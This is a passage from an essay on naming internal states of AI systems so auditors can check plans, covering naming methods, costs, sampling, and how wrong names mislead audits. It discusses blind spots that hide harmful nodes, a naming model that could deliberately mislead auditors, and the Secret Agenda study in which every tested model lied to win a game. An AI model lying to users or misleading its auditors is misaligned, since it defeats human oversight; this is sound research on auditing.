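A mixed state has the opposite problem. It is active on several unrelated kinds of input, so any single short name leaves some of them out. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each state five names. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the state's activity and sorts them by meaning into five clusters. A naming model then names what the 20 excerpts with the highest activity in each cluster have in common. If the five names are similar, the state probably has one meaning. The method gave one neuron in GPT-2 XL names about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had listed it as possibly having a single meaning.

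To test a name, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it, and compared the state's activity on those texts with its activity on ordinary ones. The score is the chance that a text written from the name activates the state more strongly, so a useless name scores about 0.5. The last column gives the score for a single name from an earlier method, which was OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and the pooled evidence of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the rest:

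| States | Best of the five names | Average of the five | Single name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 in the first row is not directly comparable with the 0.64, because a method with five attempts has more chances to succeed. In a control, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons names that belonged to other neurons. The best of five such names scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single names. PRISM's best names score clearly higher than these mismatched names, so PRISM does find real patterns in these neurons. But the average PRISM name is no better than OpenAI's, and an auditor given five names doesn't know which one is best.

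PRISM brought no improvement for sparse autoencoder features. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than features, whereas EleutherAI found the reverse. Part of the difference may come from how PRISM selects excerpts. It uses average activity over up to 512 tokens, which could work badly for a feature that activates on a single word.

Giving a state several names would help most with searches. About one in five activations of the node named "recipes" in the first section were on poisoned meals. If its strongest examples had the same proportions, about 200 of the 1,000 excerpts would concern poisoned meals, enough to form a cluster and get a name. But if the share were one in a hundred, the ten excerpts would probably be grouped into a larger cluster, and the naming model might never read them.

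Someone reading a plan would also need to know which of the five meanings applied at that moment. A program could estimate this by checking which cluster the current input most resembled. Extra names cause more collisions. With five names for each of 10 million nodes and still 100,000 distinct names, each name would apply to about 500 nodes.

### Snow in the desert

Adding more names doesn't help if people have no word for what a state represents. How often this will happen depends partly on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so different learners tend to arrive at similar ones. John Wentworth, who works on the hypothesis, explained it to Byrnes with the example of daytime. Light readings from many places in one area rise and fall together, so each carries much the same information as the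 others, and "daytime" is the word for what they share. An AI that measured light would have good reason to form the same concept.

Wentworth still expects an AI to find some concepts useful that people don't yet have, but expects people to be able to learn them. For example, someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow but could understand it after encountering some. He thinks it should then be straightforward in principle to model how people would reason about a new concept and how they would value it.

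Byrnes doubts this last step. He imagines first hearing about "ems", human minds emulated on computers, and having to decide whether he cares about their well-being. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts made him feel concern. He believes an AI with humanlike innate drives could do the same, but that anyone able to build one would arguably have solved the safety problem already. Wentworth replied that the AI only has to model human reasoning well enough to work out the answer. Byrnes thinks people decide whether to care through the same mental activity they use to make sense of any other confusing topic, so such a model would have to include nearly everything. Wentworth tentatively expects that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest.

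The two were discussing how to build a safe AI, but their disagreement also affects audits. If people can learn an unfamiliar concept, they can name it. But an audit has to end in a verdict, and an auditor who has only just grasped what a node stands for may be as unsure about it as Byrnes would be about ems. Understanding each part of a plan isn't always enough either. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone designs a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether it could be used to make bombs.

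Chess offers some evidence on how far a machine's concepts resemble human ones. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal activity and human chess concepts, as the hypothesis would predict. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, though the deeper layers might instead discard information no longer needed to choose a move. In either case, human chess vocabulary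 would be less useful for naming states in those layers.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the snow example. The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, and tried to teach them to four current or former world chess champions.

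AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a direction in its internal activity along which the preferred continuation consistently scored higher. They used as few neurons as possible to build each direction, and treated it as a candidate concept. A candidate concept is a learned pattern much like a feature, although the researchers had to construct it from the network's activity.

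They then filtered the candidates in two ways. First, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the concept had to be new to people. To test this, they checked whether they could reconstruct the concept's direction more accurately from AlphaZero's activity on its own games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

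Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
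| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and they acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. To address a similar worry about the computer students, they had trained some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

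The result supports Wentworth in that people apparently learned something from a machine without having a word for it. But the 13 concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so they don't show how many of a machine's unfamiliar concepts people could learn. An auditor couldn't discard the concepts that failed such a test, and those may be the ones that most need attention.

The researchers who found the concepts warn that it is hard to label them without oversimplifying them. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That description would also fit many moves that have nothing to do with the concept, so it would have poor precision as a name.

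An auditor could use the same approach for a node that is hard to describe. People would study inputs that activated the node and inputs that didn't, then predict whether new inputs would activate it. If they succeeded, they would have learned the concept, and any new word they agreed on could serve as its name. But studying 13 concepts took four of the world's strongest players, so this approach is realistic only for a few very important nodes.

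### Inventing a word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words for the concepts they don't share. Each word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to carry precise information. As a first demonstration, they gave a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

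Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this method in more depth. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, using requests for a particular kind of answer paired with replies of that kind. For one such word, each training reply was roughly one sentence long. They then asked the model what the word meant, although it had never seen a definition.

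To test the model's descriptions, researchers put each one into the request in place of the new word. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to that of the training examples. The longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way on average, and the best single-word synonyms only 39%. The model could therefore often describe what it had learned, but rarely in a single word.

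When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack", a connection a person would not guess. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

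If a naming model called a state "lack" and a judge model used that name to predict short answers, the name could score well and still mislead human readers. Using a different judge model might not help, since "lack" worked on two models. An auditor should therefore have people apply at least a sample of the names.

The researchers trained these words on concepts they had chosen themselves. To name an unfamiliar state, someone would have to train a word on inputs that activate it and prompt the model for a description. That might work for a feature of a language model, but a world model without language could not produce one.

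### Names from a place in a hierarchy

Sometimes a state's position among other states is the best evidence of what it stands for. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues, 2026) uses such positions to name groups that a program finds in tables of data. Its example concerns pizzerias, their pizzas and the ingredients. The program groups things that share properties and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with larger groups above the smaller ones they contain. Tomatoes, aubergines, shallots and mushrooms form a group because they are all vegan. Below it is a smaller group of summer vegan ingredients.

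The program can also group things by their links to other groups. It groups two pizzas that share no ingredients because both contain only vegan ingredients, and three pizzerias because each serves at least one such pizza. These groups have no distinguishing properties of their own, so their names have to come from the groups they link to. The deeper nodes in Byrnes's imagined world model would have to be named in much the same way.

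The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each group's properties, members and links, and had them propose short names. When the models named all 28 groups together, they agreed on 16, and all five human judges accepted 11 of those names. Four of the five disputed names were for pizzerias grouped only by the pizzas they serve. Most judges thought "vegan pizza pizzeria", for example, should be "pizzeria serving vegan pizza" or something similar.

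For the 12 groups on which the models disagreed, the judges strongly preferred Claude's names. ChatGPT made the common mistake of naming a state after its most prominent example when it called one group "spring burrata ingredient", after a single cheese. Claude called the same group "spring vegetarian ingredient". Claude made a different mistake when it named the vegan-pizza group on its own. It called these pizzerias "vegan-only", although a pizzeria needs to serve only one vegan pizza to belong to the group. Confusing "some" with "all" could reverse an auditor's verdict.

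A hierarchy helps with collisions because a state's name can combine a general term from the group above it with a qualifier that separates it from its siblings. In the example of 10 million nodes and 100,000 names, adding a qualifier with 100 possible values would be enough in principle to give every node a different name. The 100 nodes called "medicine in food" could become "medicine in food, given by a parent", "medicine in food, given secretly to an adult" and so on.

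It also offers a way to describe a concept that has no word. Someone could describe snow to the person from the desert as a kind of rain that falls frozen and settles on the ground. Schut and colleagues similarly linked one of AlphaZero's new concepts to the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrowed down its meaning without giving it a name.

But names of this kind depend on the names around them. Both models called one group "pesto pizza pizzeria", leaving out "vegan" because it was already in the name of the group above. Someone who saw that name alone in a list wouldn't know the group was vegan, so search results or a printed plan should include the names higher up. Mistakes can also spread. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that if someone misnamed the vegan ingredients "legumes-only", the pizzerias linked to them could inherit the error.

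They also suggest that a group that is hard to name may be badly defined, and recommend that experts then re-examine the data. An auditor can't assume that a hard-to-name AI state is badly defined, because it may instead represent something new to people.

The auditor would also have to find the hierarchy first. In the pizzeria data, every member of a smaller group belongs to the larger one by definition. With learned states, the auditor could look for cases where every input that activates one state also activates another. But a general feature may not activate when a more specific one does, as the sensitivity tests showed. "Algebra" would then look unrelated to "mathematics", and its name would lack the general term it should have inherited.

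## Naming millions of states and keeping the names current

If a person needs five minutes to read the evidence on a node and write a name, naming all 10 million nodes in Byrnes's example would take about 833,000 hours, or 417 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A thousand people could finish in five months, but the system would keep learning, so some of their names would be out of date before they finished.

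### What ten million names cost

Language models are much cheaper, though the price depends heavily on how much work they do for each state. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At those prices, naming 10 million nodes would cost $3.9 million to $17 million, and explaining the billion links at $0.39 each would cost $390 million.

More recent prices are mostly lower. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports paying about $0.0002 for a name from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $0.0061 for a name from an agent that called the same model 13 times. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) estimates that a name from GPT-5.2 and a set of tests by GPT-5 mini together cost $0.0235.

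| What each state gets | Per state | 10 million nodes | A billion links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name from a small model | $0.0002 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| A name from an agent using a small model | $0.0061 | $61,000 | $6.1 million |
| A name from a large model, with tests | $0.0235 | $235,000 | $23.5 million |
| A name from an agent using GPT-5.4 | $0.12 to $0.41 | $1.2 million to $4.1 million | $120 million to $410 million |
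| A name from the SPAR agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $3.9 million to $17 million | $390 million to $1.7 billion |

The GPT-5.4 row is a range because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's estimate, $0.12, looks too low. The same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of what they paid. Scaling up the price they paid gives about $0.41 for GPT-5.4, which is close to the cost of the SPAR agent's cheapest runs.

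Other sources agree on the lowest price. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* puts the cost of naming a million features at $200, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives $0.0002 per name with GPT-4o mini and about $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. Testing costs far more than naming. By EleutherAI's figures, detection and fuzzing tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost about $0.0126 per feature, some 60 times the lowest price of a name. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, $45 of it on tests.

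Most links wouldn't need their own explanation, because once both nodes have names, a link can be read as "this brand of tyre often comes with this style of hubcap". But this only works if both names are right. If 80% of the names were right and the mistakes were independent, only 64% of links would have a correct name at both ends.

These prices leave out the cost of collecting the examples, which could be the largest expense for a world model. EleutherAI's researchers ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and found that, in dictionaries of 131,000 features, an average of 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. With text closer to what the dictionaries had been trained on, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. Collecting 40 examples of a node that is active on one input in a million would take about 40 million inputs. That is easy with text but expensive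 if the inputs are hours of a robot's experience.

### The largest sets so far

EleutherAI's researchers have named millions of features and published names for several sets of dictionaries, the largest with about 262,000 features each. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had up to 34 million features, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pipeline generates descriptions of all features, but it is unclear whether all 34 million received names.

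Existing methods could therefore produce ten million names, at least for text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding features to naming them well, because automatic names are often too general or describe things that aren't in the examples.

### Cheap names for all, costly tests for a few

Since a name costs so much less than a good test, an auditor can name every state and run good tests only on the states that matter to the question. Chen and colleagues don't name the other states at all. They worked with cross-layer transcoders, networks of features that stand in for a language model's feed-forward layers. The one for Llama 3.2 1B has 524,288 features, and naming and testing them all would cost about $12,321.

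Their question was how the model completes sentences such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", where the right answer is "Arthur". They compared each sentence with an altered version and scored every active feature:

score = Σ Δa (w · g)

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activity between the two versions, w is what the feature adds to a later layer per unit of activity, and g measures how strongly the answer depends on that layer. The sum runs over all the later layers. The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring features for each sentence. Over 2,000 sentences, they kept about 4,400 different features, which would cost $103 to name and test.

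An auditor who named only the top 100 features per sentence would save work but miss much of what produces the answer. When the researchers ran the model with only 100 features per sentence, it recovered about 35% of its normal preference for the right answer, and even 800 features recovered only 76%. With 50, they lost a feature that is active on the "and" between two people's names, which seems an important clue in these sentences. The question was also very narrow, and a broader one such as "Could this plan kill people?" would involve far more states.

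The auditor could also save money by naming nodes on demand, only when they appear in a plan. At $0.0235 per node, naming a plan with 3,000 nodes would cost about $70. Later plans would cost less because the auditor could reuse names, and the total could never exceed $235,000 as long as the nodes kept their meanings. But the auditor couldn't search for poison among nodes that had no names yet.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando avoid this problem by searching activity instead of names. Their system collects prompts about a subject and prompts about other things, then looks for features that are clearly more active on the first set. A language model discards candidates that don't seem specific to the subject. For Romance languages, the system found 2,453 candidates and kept 18. For harmful requests, it kept four features from the three layers of Gemma-2 2B that it searched. The features it kept were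 much more active on prompts about their subject than on random ones, but this doesn't show how many relevant features the search missed.

It is less clear that auditors should pay for an agent to write better names. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a language model name each feature once and then revise the name up to four times, and ranked all the versions on seven measures. If all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. A revision came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% with GPT-4o mini, where the original name therefore won more often than chance would predict. These results give no reason to think the revisions improved the names, which fits Parkhamchuk and Payne's finding that their agent did no better than Delphi.

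A sensible budget for the running example might therefore look like this. The numbers of nodes in the last two rows are assumptions:

| Step | Nodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap name each | 10,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Detection and fuzzing | 10,000,000 | $126,000 |
| An agent runs experiments on nodes that may concern harm | 20,000 | $7,800 to $34,000 |
| A person spends an hour on each of the most worrying | 2,000 | one working year |

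In the third row, the agent investigates what the nodes do rather than refining their names. The results depend heavily on which 20,000 nodes the auditor chooses.

### Spreading a few human verdicts

People can't check 10 million names, but a program might learn from the names they do check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DECODE* on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, each with names from three language models. Working separately, three experts each spent about two hours judging features or pairs of features, at roughly half a minute to a minute per judgement. They decided whether the names were right and, if not, whether the problem lay in the names or the feature. For each expert, a classifier then learned from those judgements and judged the remaining features. By this method, the names were adequate for 45% to 51% of the features. Most of the other features were active on examples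 with no coherent pattern.

At that pace, one expert could cover 10 million nodes in about eight months, but the verdicts would be poor. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours preparing careful verdicts on the 233 features for which at least one expert had reached a final verdict. Kim and colleagues then scored the other verdicts against these using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, weights rare and common categories equally, and has a maximum of 1. The experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, but those the classifiers had spread scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The program had chosen many of these features because they were ambiguous, so the classifiers may do better on ordinary ones.

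The rare categories had the worst problems. Each expert put three to six features by hand in the category for names that missed a pattern in spelling or word form, and the classifiers expanded these to 70 features for one expert and 1,187 for another. A classifier trained on a handful of examples to recognise harm-related nodes could be just as erratic.

The experts were still useful. When the researchers relied on automatic scores alone, they passed 58% of the patternless features as well explained and caught 10%. The experts caught 67% to 87% in their sessions, including the spread verdicts.

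### Certifying a list by sampling

An auditor who only wants to know what share of the names is wrong can check a random sample. If a share p of all names is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen names are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if the auditor finds no errors in 3,000 random names, the error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At five minutes per name, the check takes 250 hours. The required sample size hardly depends on the number of nodes, so 3,000 names would also be enough for 10 billion nodes.

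No existing set of names would come close to passing. Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 38% of the names they examined. A sample of 3,000 names would still give a good estimate of the error rate. If 20% of the names were wrong, the estimate would usually fall between 18.5% and 21.5%.

The result also depends on the people checking the names. If they overlook half of the wrong names, a sample with no errors found supports only a 0.2% limit on the error rate. In the study by Kim and colleagues, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With that much disagreement, an error rate of 0.1% would be hard to interpret.

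Even a true error rate of 0.1% would give an auditor little protection, because it allows 10,000 wrong names, ten times the number of nodes that concern serious harm. A random sample of 3,000 nodes would include, on average, only 0.3 of those 1,000. If all 1,000 had wrong names and every other name were right, the sample would contain no errors 74% of the time, and the list would pass.

### Sampling by risk

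The auditor can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where a mistake would matter most. Suppose a screening method picks out 20,000 suspicious nodes, including 900 of the 1,000 that concern serious harm. A sample of 3,000 from this group would contain about 135 of the 900. If the auditor found no errors in the sample, they could conclude with the same 95% confidence that at most about 20 names in the group are wrong.

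The other 100 harm-related nodes would be scattered among the 9.98 million that the screening had passed. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the auditor would need to check about 299,000 randomly chosen names, which would take more than 12 working years. The result therefore depends mainly on how many harmful nodes the screening misses.

Screening by name misses dangerous nodes with harmless names. The node named "recipes", which is also active on poisoned meals, would never enter the suspicious group, so nobody would check its name. The errors that the auditor did find would mostly be harmless nodes with alarming names. A larger sample from the suspicious group wouldn't help, because the "recipes" node's name would still keep it out of that group.

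The screening should therefore use evidence that doesn't depend on the name. The auditor can look for nodes that are unusually active on harmful inputs, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search does, or that make plans more dangerous when switched on. The auditor can also flag nodes that are closely linked to ones already confirmed as harmful, and nodes on which naming models disagree, since Kim and colleagues used disagreement as a sign that a name might be unreliable. But a node that is active only when the system considers harming someone, and only in situations nobody has staged, would pass most of these checks.

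### A model that keeps learning

All these figures assume that the nodes stay the same, but Byrnes expects an AI working at human speed to edit its world model as often as it consults it. At five times a second, that makes 432,000 edits a day. He asked his correspondent whether people would inspect each edit, which would slow the system enormously, or whether a program would, and if so how. He argued that a cautious firm would have to keep stopping its system for another large research project while a competitor ran 100,000 copies at full speed.

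The correspondent answered that interpreting the world model would be much easier than building such an AI. He expected the model to be more compact than today's largest language models and aligned with the human mind. He thought engineers could separate it from the part of the system that chooses actions, run that part in simulation and throw it away if it behaved suspiciously. To deal with competitors, he proposed a collective embargo on superintelligence research.

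A compact model with familiar concepts would be cheaper to name, but the cost of the first set of names is already manageable. The correspondent's answer doesn't address how the states change as the model learns. The names would stay valid for a frozen copy, but Byrnes argues that an AI can't do anything of great consequence, such as building a company, without continuing to learn. The embargo would remove the pressure from competitors, but only if governments could agree on it and enforce it.

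Byrnes is right that people can't inspect every edit. If each inspection took five minutes, one day's edits would keep 4,500 people busy for eight hours. A program could keep up with one system. If every edit required naming and testing one node again, at $0.0235 per node, the program would cost about $10,000 a day. For 100,000 copies that all learned different things, it would cost about $1 billion a day.

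But most edits wouldn't require a new name. If the strength of the link between a tyre and a hubcap rises from 0.16209 to 0.16210, both nodes keep their meanings. An auditor could run a fixed set of inputs through the system every night and retest only the nodes whose activity had changed noticeably. Suppose node 4505739 was active on 100 of the inputs last week and 100 this week, but only 60 are the same. The overlap is 60 of the 140 inputs that activated it in either week, or 0.43, so the name needs another test. This method would miss changes in a node that none of the inputs activate. It would also need to detect new nodes, which a system like AXIOM creates whenever its existing ones don't fit.

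Certificates would expire too. If one name in 10,000 became wrong each day, an error rate of 0.1% would double in ten days.

### How far the states differ between training runs

A firm may also replace its system with one trained from scratch. The old names are useful only if the new system has learned similar states, and evidence from sparse autoencoders is discouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values.

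Because the numbering of features is arbitrary, the researchers used a standard algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, comparing first what activates the features and then what the features add to the model's activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions). In a dictionary of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, compared with 30% in one of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

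Many of the features without a counterpart were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.87 on detection. Its nearest match in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Features that were active more often were more likely to reappear. If 30% of the names carried over to a new system, an auditor could reuse the names of about 300 of the 1,000 harm-related nodes, and probably fewer because those nodes are rarely active.

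Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older training method, found that more than 90% of features were shared. A list of names made for one dictionary size also can't simply be extended to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain features with information that smaller ones lack, and that many features in larger dictionaries can be broken down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

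In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and predict its output. Unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them also seem to cover the same small region of the model's internal space in every run, but each run divides the region differently, so an auditor might do better to name the whole region than its separate features. Still, an average over ordinary text reveals little about a feature that matters only once in a million inputs.

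The nodes of a world model might be more stable, because they belong to the system itself. They would keep their numbers while the system learned, and copies of a saved system would start with the same nodes. But two separately trained systems could divide up the world differently.

### A shared atlas of names

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a way to avoid starting again with every new model. They train one dictionary on a panel of several models at once, name its features once, and then connect each new model to it:

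1. All the panel models read the same text. An encoder turns their combined activity into one list of feature values, z, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activity from z.
2. A language model names the features. Wu and Che treat these names as hypotheses that need testing.
3. When a new model arrives, it reads some text along with the panel. If its activity is h, the researchers fit a linear map D so that Dz comes as close as possible to h. The features and their names don't change.
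4. What the map misses is the residual, r = h − Dz. The researchers train a small sparse autoencoder on it, and the features of this second dictionary need names of their own.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and built two atlases of 65,536 features each, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, so that they could treat the omitted model as new. In one test, fitting the map for Mistral took only 52,622 tokens, compared with 400 million for training a new dictionary. The residual dictionaries had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, so an auditor would need far fewer new names than for a whole new atlas. But Wu and Che limited these dictionaries to 8,192 features, and larger ones might have found more.

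The map also left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activity and 73% of the variation in Qwen's unexplained, compared with 31% to 53% for models in the panel. Wu and Che report only 12% unexplained for versions of Mistral that they had modified, which is hard to reconcile with the 59% figure.

To test whether the residual contains anything the panel lacks, they gave both new models three odd habits, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They trained a residual dictionary on answers with and without each habit, then ranked its features by how much more active they were when the habit appeared. A feature for the habit ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, an ordinary dictionary ranked such a feature 12th on average, and a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and one other model ranked it ninth. Turning down the six top-ranked residual features stopped the habit altogether.

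This is a good result, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had examples of it. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour would have no examples to rank the features by. And an auditor who did have examples would probably have time to read the top 12 features of an ordinary dictionary.

The atlas has a more basic limitation as a guide to what a particular model represents, because the values in z come entirely from the panel. An active "poison" feature means that the panel models represented poison when processing the text. The map shows only how the new model's activity usually varies with that feature. If the new model alone represented poison, that could appear only in the residual, whose features have no names yet.

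The choice of panel also affects which features look unusual. Qwen's residual included a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting public order before individual rights. When Wu and Che turned these features down, Qwen stressed law and order in 42% of its answers to certain social questions, down from 100%. They point out that all four panel models were trained in the West, and that the atlas might have included these features if the panel had contained models closer to Qwen. By the same logic, if every panel model deceived its users in the same way, the deception would look normal when compared with the atlas.

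At first, a brain-like AI would have no panel of similar, already studied systems to be compared with. An auditor could instead use saved copies of the same system as the panel, and look in the residual for whatever the system had learned since they were saved. Wu and Che tested only finished models, so nobody knows how well this would work. The auditor would have to keep the original copies in the panel and add no recent ones. Otherwise, a slow change for the worse would become part of the atlas and disappear from the residual.

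## How wrong names corrupt an audit

A wrong name does no damage until an auditor relies on it. What happens then depends on the direction of the mistake.

The most dangerous mistake is to give a harmful state a harmless name. The node named "recipes" looks harmless in a plan even when it stands for a poisoned meal, so the auditor has no reason to check again. Giving a harmless state an alarming name causes a false alarm, as would happen if the protective node 4505739 were named "poison". False alarms waste time and can lead to an unfair verdict, but they attract attention, so someone may find the mistake.

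A name that is too broad can turn a true finding into a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an auditor switches off a node named "deception" and the system stops telling customers that their late parcels are nearly there. The node does cause the false statements, but it is active only when the system tells people what they want to hear, not during bluffing, fraud or cover-ups. Readers of the audit report will look for signs that the system is trying to cheat customers, when the fault is that it has learned to please them.

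### When 99.9% of the names are right

Suppose that a naming project gives harmless names to 5% of the 1,000 harm-related nodes in the running example, and harmful-sounding names to 0.1% of the other 9,999,000:

| | Name suggests harm | Name sounds harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Node concerns serious harm | 950 | 50 |
| Node does not | 9,999 | 9,989,001 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 |

Only about one name in 1,000 is wrong, yet 91% of the nodes that a search for harm returns are harmless. Checking all 10,949 at five minutes each would take one person about 912 hours, less than half a working year, so these false alarms are manageable. The 50 missed nodes are worse, because checking the search results will not find them. For a search, the naming model should be biased towards alarming names. If that doubled the false alarms but halved the misses, checking would take another 833 hours and find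 25 more harmful nodes.

Naming errors matter more when an auditor reads a plan. If 1% of names are wrong, a plan of 3,000 nodes contains about 30 wrong names. Most of these would probably confuse one harmless thing with another, such as tyres with hubcaps. But at the rate in the table, about three would be alarming names on harmless nodes. If the errors were independent, 95% of harmless plans would contain at least one such name, so an auditor who rejected every plan with an alarming name would reject nearly every plan. Judging by the names that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked, even 1% is optimistic.

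### One blind spot

A harmful plan often involves several harm-related nodes, and the auditor needs to recognise only one of them. Suppose any of three nodes would reveal the harm, and each has a 5% chance of being given a name that wrongly sounds harmless. If the errors are independent, the auditor misses all three in 0.05³ of cases, or one in 8,000.

In practice, one naming model usually names all three nodes from the same kind of evidence. If it names states after their commonest examples, it will give a harmless name to every node on which harm is the rare case. Let *b* be the chance that such a blind spot hides all three nodes at once, and *e* the chance that a node gets a harmless name for some other reason. The auditor still misses each node 5% of the time if *b* + (1 − *b*)*e* = 0.05, but now misses all three with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*e*³:

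| Share of misses due to the blind spot | How often the auditor misses all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 |
| A tenth | 1 in 196 |
| Half | 1 in 40 |
| Nine tenths | 1 in 22 |
| All | 1 in 20 |

A blind spot that causes just a tenth of the misses makes a complete miss about 40 times as likely. Testing names individually can't reveal the problem, because the error rate for a single node is the same in every row.

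A second naming model helps only if it has different blind spots, which is uncertain when both learned from similar text. *SAFER* (2025) relies on GPT-4o alone to identify safety-related features in a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training. It keeps only the candidate features that GPT-4o gives the top score of 5 for relevance to safety. If GPT-4o consistently underrated one kind of harm, the analysis would lose all the features for it. A naming model might also mislead auditors deliberately, and it would then misname the states that matter most.

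### Features that stayed silent during lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested whether features named for deception are active when a language model lies. It used an adapted party game in which the model secretly leads one of two factions and wins if the other players elect it president. The model reads a prepared record of the first five rounds, and in the sixth, two players demand to know its faction. Telling the truth would probably lose the model the game, and although the rules forbid lying, nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once. Because the instructions told them to play "ruthlessly to win", this result is poor evidence of how often models lie unprompted, but the game did produce clear lies to examine.

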